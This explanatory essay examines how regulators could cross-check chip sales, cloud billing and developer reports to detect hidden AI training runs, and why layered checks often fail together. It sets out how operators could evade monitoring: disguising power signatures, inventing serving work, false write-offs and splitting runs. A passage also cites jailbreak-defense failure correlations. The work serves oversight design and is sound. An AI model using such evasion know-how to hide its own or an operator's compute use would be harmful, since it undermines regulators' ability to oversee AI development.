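# Cross-checking chip sales, cloud reports and developer disclosures in AI oversight

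## Who holds records of AI computing power

Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and weeks or months of computing. The chip seller, the data center operator, and the model developer each keep records, and governments have begun to ask all three for reports. These reporting duties apply at three points in the supply chain, called layers: chip sale, data center or cloud, and developer.

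Requiring a chip seller, a data center and a developer each to report may tell a regulator more than a single report would, or it may produce the same fact three times. Much depends on what records these firms keep in the ordinary course of business, since a reporting duty mostly draws out information a firm already has.

### How to measure a training run

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially updates an AI model. Engineers state its size in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A run of 10^26 FLOP contains a hundred trillion trillion of them. FLOP per second is something else, a speed, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula that connects the two:

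FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. It stays well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumes 34% utilization and estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would then need around 60,000 H100s (the NVIDIA chip usually used for such comparisons) for 90 days. That looks high, because the fastest H100 has a rated peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which gives about 38,000 chips at the same utilization and duration. A slower version of the chip would account for some of the difference. Two agencies with the same chip count could easily disagree about whether it was enough for a run of that size.

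The disagreement would matter because some legal duties apply only above a set amount of computing, called a compute threshold. The thresholds that recur in legislation are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be reportable under the first but not the second.

Export controls on chips use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. Researchers who add up chips from several makers often prefer the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI's public set of estimates of who controls the world's AI chips, calculates it by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million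 of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Both units measure capacity and don't show how long the chips ran or what they were used for.

### From chip designer to training run

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) name NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom as the main chip designers, with TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea doing most of the manufacturing. Other firms then package the chips and build them into computers. NVIDIA is setting up a production line in the United States, for which its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC for the chips, Amkor and SPIL for packaging, and Foxconn and Wistron for assembly.

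Server builders such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Super Micro assemble the packaged chips and thousands of cheaper parts into servers and racks. Carpinelli and colleagues consider this stage much harder to trace than earlier stages because it involves so many components and takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the final data centers, such as Mexico.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that some customers buy finished hardware from the chip designer, some from a server builder, and others through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world, and the original seller can most easily lose track of a chip at this stage.

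Most large concentrations of chips end up with a compute provider, a firm that rents computing power to others. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold 65% of the global cloud market. NVIDIA's *Revenue by Market Platform* lists $89.0 billion in revenue from data-center products for the quarter that ended in July 2026, with $48.7 billion from the biggest cloud and internet companies and $40.3 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. The supply chain ends with the customer who rents the chips and trains a model on them.

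Companies along this chain record the same chips at different times. Chip vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI points out that weeks or months more can pass between the delivery of hardware and its first use in a working data center. A seller's report and a data center's report for the same quarter can therefore differ even if both are accurate.

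One company can also occupy more than one layer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power, but Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on chips their parent companies own, so the data-center operator and the developer are the same firm. Google also designs its TPU chips, together with Broadcom. A cloud report about Gemini, Google's family of models, would be Google's report on itself. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should cover such cases, so that a company cannot escape a provider's duties by describing its usage as internal. This would close a loophole, but the reports would still not come from an independent party.

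Mixed arrangements are common too. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Meta owns many chips and also rents capacity from Google and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and resells it to its own customers, so the smaller clouds' records may list Microsoft but not the customers using the machines.

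### What chip sellers know

A chip seller's records include serial numbers, purchase orders, invoices and, for exports, license papers and shipping documents. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could take a random sample of chips and trace each one through contracts, bills of lading (the carrier's record of a shipment) and warehouse logs to the facility where it should be. They rate the method's effectiveness as low on its own, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

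Sellers also run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and who owns it. Avellar and Grunewald propose a stricter version for high-risk sales, in which the seller would collect shareholdings, executives' names, facility addresses and the intended use, and would screen the buyer against five sets of US restricted-party lists. Because the check happens before the sale, it does not show what the buyer does a year later.

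NVIDIA's accounts illustrate how a chip seller's knowledge of its customers becomes less certain beyond the first buyer. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA reported that three direct customers brought in 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue. For indirect customers, who buy through those direct customers, it gave only an estimate drawing on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It assigns revenue to countries by the direct customer's headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. According to NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, an estimated 76% of fiscal 2026 data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

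Even the way a seller classifies its buyers can change. NVIDIA first reported $37.9 billion in sales to the biggest cloud and internet companies for the April quarter. Three months later, after a reclassification, it revised that figure to $43.1 billion, with the data-center total unchanged. These are disclosures for investors, and NVIDIA's internal records are probably more detailed. Still, a regulator could not simply copy a list of final users from a seller's records.

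Sellers have limited legal reason to find out where their chips go after a resale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA and the server builders are not liable under US law for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. They may not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if an order is suspicious.

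A chip registry, a database of who holds which chips and where, would track chips after their first sale. The version in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would log serial numbers, ownership history, declared use and every transfer. Even a complete registry, though, would show only what the chips are declared to be doing. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) stress that the location and ownership of chips reveal a limited amount about their use, since so many owners rent them out. They also cite older estimates from Amazon's cloud division and NVIDIA that 80% to 90% of AI computing goes to running finished models for users. If those estimates are still roughly right, most chips on a registry are not training models at a given moment.

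### What data centers know

Compute providers commonly bill by the GPU-hour, one hour on one AI chip, so they must record which customer had which hardware and for how long. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers, interviewed several of them, and found that they also collect other information, including names, billing addresses, IP addresses, power consumption and the traffic between machines.

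Customers can fake much of the identity information in a cloud provider's records, but Heim and colleagues judge the billing data on hardware and hours very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. The records don't include code or training data, because cloud services deliberately prevent the provider from inspecting either.

A cloud provider can use billing records alone to work out a customer's compute budget, the total computation that the rented chips could have delivered. This total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run on those chips, but it does not show that a large run took place, since the customer might have used the chips to train several small models or to run an existing one.

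Telling these apart requires a closer look at how the machines behave. A large training run tends to keep its chips steadily busy, with regular communication between them and little outside traffic. In one set of experiments, software that learned such patterns from more than 3,000 workloads identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues, who report the result, doubt that it would carry over directly to commercial clouds, because researchers had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody had tried to disguise them. They add that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error can mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

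A cloud provider's records also cover only its own services. If a customer rents from two providers, each records only part of the customer's total usage. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think that audits of cloud usage would need a platform where providers share information, similar to the one that banks use against fraud.

### What developers know

Only the developer can say which model a computation produced. Its engineers know the model's design, the training data, the number of chips used and the length of the run, and they have the results of any safety tests. According to Sastry and colleagues, the US government typically learned of an advanced model only when the company announced it, until a 2023 executive order (since revoked) required companies to notify the government.

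Regulators have to take a developer's word for its own records of computing power. Heim and colleagues expect stronger incentives to obscure results in the future. A missing report could mean that the developer trained nothing above the threshold, or that it did and did not report it. Developers also have some freedom in deciding what to count, because development includes design experiments, the main training and later refinement, and Sastry and colleagues note that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardized. A cloud provider that cannot see the code cannot correct the developer's choice.

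### Mutual checks or duplicate burden

Supporters of reporting at several layers rely on these differences. A seller counts chips, a provider counts hours and a developer counts models, so something omitted from one set of records may show up in another. Finding such omissions requires reconciliation, which means comparing separately made records of the same thing and investigating where they disagree. Suppose that a seller's records place 10,000 serial numbers in a data center and the operator's inventory matches 9,600 of them, leaving 400 unexplained. Some of these discrepancies will be innocent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, which would account for about 45 of the 400 after a year. Shipping delays might explain more, but someone would have to ask about the rest.

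Heim and colleagues apply the same idea at the next step, between the provider and the developer. A developer would tell its provider what it was using the chips for, such as several small models, and the provider would check that the actual usage matched. They present this as a complement to rules for developers, not a substitute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for it, giving each firm a reason to watch the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the most ambitious position, that governments can rule out secret, dangerous AI development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something else. This would require records from more than one layer.

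The opposing view is based on the overlap between these records. The chip seller and the cloud provider may both run a know-your-customer (KYC) check on the same company, which then identifies itself again in its own report. If the seller and provider simply ask the company what it intends to do and record the answer, the regulator receives the same statement three times, and a lie would appear in all three reports. Where the developer owns the data center, it is also the provider, so the provider's report adds little.

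Some of the clearest accounts of the drawbacks of reporting come from people who favor it. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator that pools such data would become an unusually attractive target for commercial and state espionage. Heim and colleagues note that opponents of a US proposal to make cloud companies verify every foreign customer called it ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to the few customers who rent computing power at the scale needed for the largest models. This addresses the complaint about breadth, though those customers would still file more than once.

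Someone also has to read the filings and compare them, or they can't serve as a check on each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million that the administration requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully close the gap.

Both sides could be right about different pairs of records. A developer's FLOP total and an independent provider's billing log are measured separately, so comparing them can reveal an error in either. Comparing two KYC files cannot reveal an error in the customer declaration they both rely on. Even the promising comparisons require a conversion, because chip sales records don't include hours of use and GPU-hour records don't name the model. That conversion depends on assumptions about utilization and peak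 speed that a developer may have reason to dispute.

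## How three sets of records can expose an unreported training run

A developer that leaves a training run out of its reports still has to obtain chips and computing hours for it. A regulator with all three sets of records can look for signs of the run by checking for chips that were sold but never reached a declared site, and for computing hours that no declared work explains.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early version of this idea, which combines records of who owns each chip, logs that the chips save automatically, and a transcript of every training run, meaning the developer's stored data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors need the ownership records to detect chips that a company bought but did not report, and they need the transcript to interpret the chips' logs.

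### Two balance sheets

Every chip that a seller has delivered should be somewhere:

chips sold = installed at declared sites + in stock or transit + retired or lost + unexplained remainder

Suppose sellers have delivered one million H100s. Data-center operators list 930,000 of them at declared sites, distributors and server builders hold 45,000, and owners have written off 5,000. That leaves 20,000 chips, or 2%, unaccounted for.

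The 930,000 chips at declared sites are the starting point for a balance of computing time, which covers a fixed period such as 90 days:

declared chips × peak speed × utilization × time = declared training + other declared use + idle time + unexplained remainder

All the terms are in FLOP, so idle time means the computation that the idle chips would have done at the same utilization. Other declared use is mostly running finished models for users. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the aim is for a data center to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that would issue receipts covering a chip's work and idle periods. A developer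 could then prove, without revealing what it had run, that it had trained nothing above a threshold.

| Term | Who supplies it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Chip seller | The seller omits a delivery |
| Installed at declared sites | Data-center operator | The operator lists chips it has moved or resold |
| In stock or transit | Distributors, resellers, server builders | A reseller lists chips it has already delivered |
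| Retired or lost | Last owner | The owner reports working chips as broken |
| Peak speed | Chip designer | The rating is for one number format and the customer uses a faster one |
| Utilization | Developer | The developer understates its efficiency |
| Declared training | Developer | The developer omits a run or understates its size |
| Other declared use | Compute provider and its customers | The provider or customer exaggerates the work of serving users |
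| Idle time | Data-center operator | The operator reports busy chips as idle |

The seller's figure is probably the easiest to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging leading AI chips need, and only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. A seller that left a shipment out of its report would still have bought packaging and memory for it.

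Shavit notes that spot checks of the serial numbers on installed chips would also confirm that the owner has not secretly resold them. Chips written off as broken are harder to account for, because someone could repair them and use them elsewhere. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

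An operator hiding a training run has a reason to exaggerate its other work in the computing-time balance. An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists some ways to do this, such as claiming to have run a job more times than it did, or submitting code full of calculations that the chips never performed. The risk is greatest where the developer owns the data center, because it supplies every figure in the balance except the chips' peak speed.

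### How small a run could stay hidden

At a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,500 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^25 takes about 3,250.

The 20,000 missing chips could produce about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough for six runs of 10^25 FLOP but well short of one run of 10^26. A regulator whose count is accurate to within 2% could therefore rule out a hidden 10^26 run of that length on undeclared chips, but not several smaller ones. To rule out a single 10^25 run, it would have to account for all but about 3,250 chips, or 0.3% of the market, which is fewer than the 5,000 write-offs.

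These results depend heavily on the length of the run, since fewer chips can reach the same total if they run for longer.

| Length of run | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | What 20,000 chips could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,750 | 97,500 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 90 days | 3,250 | 32,500 | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 180 days | 1,630 | 16,300 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 365 days | 800 | 8,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

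The missing chips would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 146 days. They could also get there in 90 days at 65% utilization, although Baker and colleagues give about 50% as a level that training commonly achieves. The smallest run that a chip count can detect therefore has no fixed size, and depends on what the regulator is willing to assume about the hidden operator:

smallest detectable run = unexplained chips × peak speed × utilization × longest plausible running time

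Koopmanschap and Barten use similar reasoning when they subtract the chips that researchers can trace to an owner from total production. They treat the rest as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, because the untraced chips may belong to many unconnected owners. Real remainders are much larger than the one in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten's is on the order of a million chips, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025.

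A regulator that cannot find the chips in the records could look for the data center in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these images reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because cooling equipment of that size is unusual on a building with such a small footprint. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment resembles that on hospitals and supermarkets. By this standard, the facility for the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would be visible, while those for the 90-day run of 10^25 and the year-long run of 10^26 would fall below the limit. The limit comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. An operator could also spread the chips over several buildings, which is partly why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips in preference to searching for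 data centers.

Running longer with fewer chips helps an operator much less against inspections of chips already on the list. In Shavit's design, each chip saves a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) at random times, and an inspector who finds one snapshot from a prohibited run can prove the violation. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips, but each chip faces twice as many inspections. Shavit calculates that stretching out the run improves the operator's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

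For an owner of 100,000 H100s, only about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice a threshold of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. With a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP, the number rises to around 770. However, many chips already in use lack the security features that this design requires, and an inspector picking from a list of declared chips would never pick one of the 20,000 that are missing.

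### Why computing time is harder to balance than chips

Chips have serial numbers, so two people can count the chips in a room and agree, but they can't read utilization off a chip in the same way. Baker and colleagues cite utilization values from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, hardware and software.

A small error in estimated utilization matters a lot when the regulator applies the estimate to a whole market. At 40% utilization, the 930,000 declared chips would perform about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. At 41%, they would perform another 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than all 20,000 missing chips could produce in the same period. An error of one percentage point in utilization therefore adds more uncertainty to the computing-time balance than a 2% counting error adds to the chip balance.

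It makes more sense to draw up the computing-time balance for one cluster at a time, though the problem doesn't go away. Take a developer that declares a 10^26 run on 32,500 chips for 90 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe a method that converts the declared FLOP back into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

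Baker and colleagues would have the regulator assume a high utilization, so that a developer cannot gain hidden computing time by being more efficient than expected. If the regulator assumes 50%, the declared run accounts for only 56 million chip-hours and leaves 14 million unexplained. An honest developer that ran at 40% would then be unable to account for a fifth of its chip-hours, equivalent to a secret run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator accepted 40% and the developer had secretly reached 50%, the same 14 million hours would be enough for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best utilization that similar clusters have achieved in practice, and helping honest operators reach it.

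Compute totals also depend on how operations are counted. Training software often repeats calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. A company might therefore declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The company could honestly report either number, but only the larger one belongs in a total of all the computation the chips performed.

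The chip time spent serving users is another large and uncertain quantity. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and declares that 70,000 of them served users for the whole period. If it exaggerates by 5%, it frees 3,500 chips, enough for a 10^25 run in 90 days. Even an accurate log of chip-hours can miss training that shares a chip with declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this kind of sharing on an H200, one of NVIDIA's later chips, by running training as an additional process on the capacity that serving left spare.

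Kimpson could detect this training by measuring the electric current the chip drew. He recorded the current during idle time and serving, then flagged anything that looked different, which caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training. However, the baseline recording must not contain any training. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no alarm on permitted work. An operator that ran training during the baseline recording could therefore hide later training from the monitor without anyone noticing. The experiment also used a single chip and a very small model.

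A power meter on a whole building might be more practical. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this rhythm. On simulated power data, it caught at least 96% of the training runs that operators hadn't tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

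Operators could disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest disguise escaped detection over a full day in up to 13% of runs, but in small-scale training it required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same model quality. If the same increase applied at full scale, a developer trying to match a 10^25-operation run in secret would need roughly 6,300 to 11,900 chips for 90 days, compared with 3,250 without the disguise. The extra chips would make the hidden run easier to notice in either balance, which partly offsets the benefit of the disguise. Nobody has yet confirmed these results with power data from a real training facility.

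Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, and a meter registers only the total. An operator can run its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the saved energy on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on what could stay hidden this way:

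hidden operations = (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Based on measurements on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, the hidden work is estimated to reach, in the worst case, 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. This worst case assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

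The limit falls to 0.059 when the inspectors have the most favorable set of extra powers, which include rerunning the declared work under the same conditions. If that fraction applied to the 32,500 H100s in the example, the operator could still hide about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A power meter could therefore help a regulator notice a second run of 10^26 FLOP, but only if the operator cooperated extensively, and it could not rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP.

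### Which balance finds which kind of violation

Baker and colleagues start from the framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a country's declarations are correct and complete. They divide the work for AI into four subgoals. Two are to check that a company used its computing power as declared and that the models and data it declared comply with the rules. The other two are to find undeclared uses of declared clusters and to find undeclared clusters.

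The chip balance helps find undeclared clusters, since chips missing from every declared site must be somewhere else. The computing-time balance helps find undeclared uses of declared clusters. It relies on declarations of how the chips were used, but neither balance confirms that those declarations are genuine, so a company can make the numbers add up by inventing enough work for its chips.

Regulators would need other methods to check declared work, such as rerunning randomly chosen parts of it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 random checks would detect the problem with 96% confidence, regardless of the total number of records. They propose devices that record a fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data center, so that inspectors can later compare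 those fingerprints with the operator's account. Their system addresses false declarations and undeclared uses of a known cluster, but not undeclared clusters, so someone would still have to count the chips.

The rule being enforced determines how much of this is necessary. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how many chips a company may own requires only the search for undeclared clusters, because what the chips are doing doesn't matter. A duty to report large training runs requires both balances, since a developer could hide a run in either place.

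Baker and colleagues argue that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest subgoal, because a rational cheater will exploit that one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall and smaller clusters matter more, but they find that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities. If regulators could track every new chip from the factory, however, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the system began.

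A cheater could also split a violation between the two balances. In the example, a developer could do half of a 10^26 run on 16,250 missing chips and the other half in unexplained hours at a declared data center. Each half is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so two regulators who each looked for a complete 10^26 run might both miss it. Baker and colleagues would leave a margin for this, for instance by setting each check at half the overall threshold. The regulator could then leave no more than 16,250 chips, or 1.6% of the market, unaccounted for, so a 2% counting error would no longer be small enough even for a 90-day run.

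Some researchers doubt that compute totals are enough. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that checking a model's total training FLOP, or how compute is split between training and serving, would not stop a government from developing AI in secret. He would collect evidence that identifies each piece of work. He is mainly concerned with rules on how companies build and use models, and totals reveal very little about that. His objection is weaker against a duty to report runs above a compute threshold, because the total determines whether a run must be reported.

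### What a mismatch proves

An unexplained remainder gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained a model or broke a rule. The 20,000 missing chips might reflect shipping delays, or a sale counted twice because a chip designer and a server builder both reported it. They might also belong to hundreds of small owners who could never combine them for one run. The developer with 14 million unexplained chip-hours may have trained its model less efficiently than the regulator assumed.

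Records that balance don't prove compliance either. An owner can hide missing chips with false write-offs, and an operator can hide unreported training by inventing users. Errors can also cancel out, for example if one site counts some chips twice while chips have disappeared from another.

Cankaya writes that a mismatch in any technical check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if operators can blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if regulators treat every discrepancy as deliberate. He concludes that both sides need to test the system for typical false alarms in advance, and agree on a procedure for disclosing more information in stages until they establish the cause.

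Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator could first ask for clarification, then investigate particular sites or companies more closely. In the example, it could start by sending the missing serial numbers to distributors and resellers. For the 14 million chip-hours, inspectors could rerun part of the declared training and measure whether it achieves only 40% utilization.

More intrusive steps would include letting inspectors examine the developer's code. In an extreme case, the regulator could order the operator to switch off some of its clusters during the investigation, at a high economic cost. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for cases that remain ambiguous, because a company might otherwise commit a serious violation through many small discrepancies, each with a plausible excuse.

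## When several checks protect better than one

A regulator can also use several reports without comparing their totals. Each firm along the supply chain looks for signs of a violation, and the regulator acts if any of them finds one. This is the usual form of defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

Suppose that the chip seller, the compute provider and the developer each run a check, and that each check misses 20% of violations. No one has measured how often reports on AI computing miss violations, so the 20%, like the other rates in these examples, is only an illustration. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same violation is the product of their miss rates:

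0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and criticizes people for recommending more layers without saying how much each one helps. By this formula, the third check adds a lot of protection, cutting the share of missed violations from 4% to 0.8%.

The result holds only if one check's failure tells you nothing about whether the others will fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much depends on this. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same cases, they will all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

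### Failures that the checks share

Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes. A common-cause failure is one event or falsehood that defeats several safeguards at once, and reliability engineers often describe its weight with a ratio called the beta factor (β), the share of each check's failures that hits all the checks together. For three checks with the same miss rate m:

overall miss rate ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)³

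If each check misses 20% of violations and a tenth of those misses are common to all three, the common misses make up 2% of violations. All three checks also miss another 0.18³, or about 0.6%, by independent failures. Together they miss about 2.6% of violations, more than three times the 0.8% that fully independent checks would miss.

| Share of failures common to all | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
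|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

If a tenth of failures are common to all the checks, adding a fourth check would lower the rate at which they all fail only from 2.6% to 2.1%, and adding more could never bring it below 2%. Once more than about 18% of failures are common, three checks do worse than two fully independent ones.

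Dung and Mai conclude that a safeguard with different weaknesses from the others is often worth more than a more reliable one that fails when they do. The same is true here. Adding a third check of the same kind to the two that together miss 5.2% of violations lowers the miss rate to 2.6%. Adding a completely independent check that misses 40% of violations lowers it to 2.1%, even though that check is twice as likely to fail as another of the same kind.

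Engineers have often assumed independence because it is so hard to measure. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that US aviation regulators want safety-critical parts to fail no more than once in a billion hours, a rate no laboratory test could show. Manufacturers meet this standard by multiplying the failure rates of duplicate parts. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

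### What makes reporting layers depend on each other

The simplest reason several checks fail together is copying, as when a cloud provider's report repeats the customer's statement. A false company identity can also pass every check. The seller and the cloud provider may both accept the same shell company on the basis of the same forged ownership papers, and the shell files no developer report because nobody knows it develops AI. A forged inspection could satisfy both the seller and the export-control agency.

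Common ownership also reduces the number of real checks. A developer that deliberately hides a run will leave it out of its own report, so developer reports miss close to 100% of these violations. If the seller's and provider's checks are independent, together they would still miss only 4%. But if the developer also owns the data center, only the seller's check is left, and the miss rate returns to 20%.

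Checks can fail together even without a shared source, because some violators are better at hiding. Suppose one violator in five is skilled, and each of three checks misses 80% of skilled violators and 5% of careless ones. Each check then misses 20% of violators on average. Even if the checks are independent within each group, about 10% of violators escape all three, and nearly all of them are skilled.

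There is some evidence of this pattern in another kind of AI safeguard. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The researchers could measure fifteen pairs of defenses, and failures were positively correlated in every pair, at 0.30 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that they always coincide. Almost all of these correlations disappeared when the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty. The test covered only one model and one attacker, so it is weak evidence about company reports, but I expect the same mechanism wherever violators differ in skill.

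Skilled violators also choose which resellers and cloud providers to use. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that safety systems face random hazards and human error, while security systems face intelligent people, who may think of a strategy that the designers did not. If two checks each miss 20% of violations because a fifth of resellers and a fifth of cloud providers never look, a violator who knows which ones can pass both checks every time.

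A shared design can create the same weakness. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) write that redundant parts rarely fail independently, and that identical parts save the most on design but can all carry the same design error. Reporting rules have a similar trade-off. Using one definition of a training run for all three layers would make the reports cheaper to write and easier to compare, but any kind of training the definition left out would be missing from all three.

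### False alarms

Adding checks also adds chances to accuse an honest firm. Suppose each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of honest firms, independently of the others. If the regulator acts on any flag, it will act against 1 − 0.95³ of honest firms, or about 14%. If it waits for two flags, it will act against about 0.7% of honest firms, but the share of violators it catches will fall from 99% to 90%.

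The difference between these rules matters more because violators are probably rare. If one firm in 200 is a violator, acting on any flag means acting on about 28 honest firms as well as the guilty one. Waiting for two flags cuts the number of honest firms to one or two.

| Rule | Violators caught | Honest firms flagged | Share of flagged firms that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 80% | 5% | 7% |
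| Any one flag out of three | 99% | 14% | 3% |
| At least two flags | 90% | 0.7% | 38% |
| All three flags | 51% | 0.01% | 95% |

A flag under the any-flag rule is therefore weaker evidence than a flag from a single check. This matters a great deal if a flag stops chip deliveries, but it may not matter if the regulator only sends a letter asking for documents, since 29 letters are manageable. A regulator could ask questions after one flag and save costly measures, such as stopping deliveries, for firms with two flags.

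The two-flag rule also relies on the checks making errors independently. An honest company whose name resembles that of a restricted firm might trigger a false alarm at both the seller and the cloud provider. If all three checks share a tenth of their false alarms, the rule flags 1.1% of honest firms, and the guilty share of flagged firms drops from 38% to 29%. Deliberate concealment weakens the rule more. If the developer's report never raises a flag, the other two checks must both flag a violator, and the regulator catches only 64% of violators.

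### The office that reads the reports

In the best-known picture of layered defenses, the psychologist James Reason compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving (*Human error*, 2000). A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

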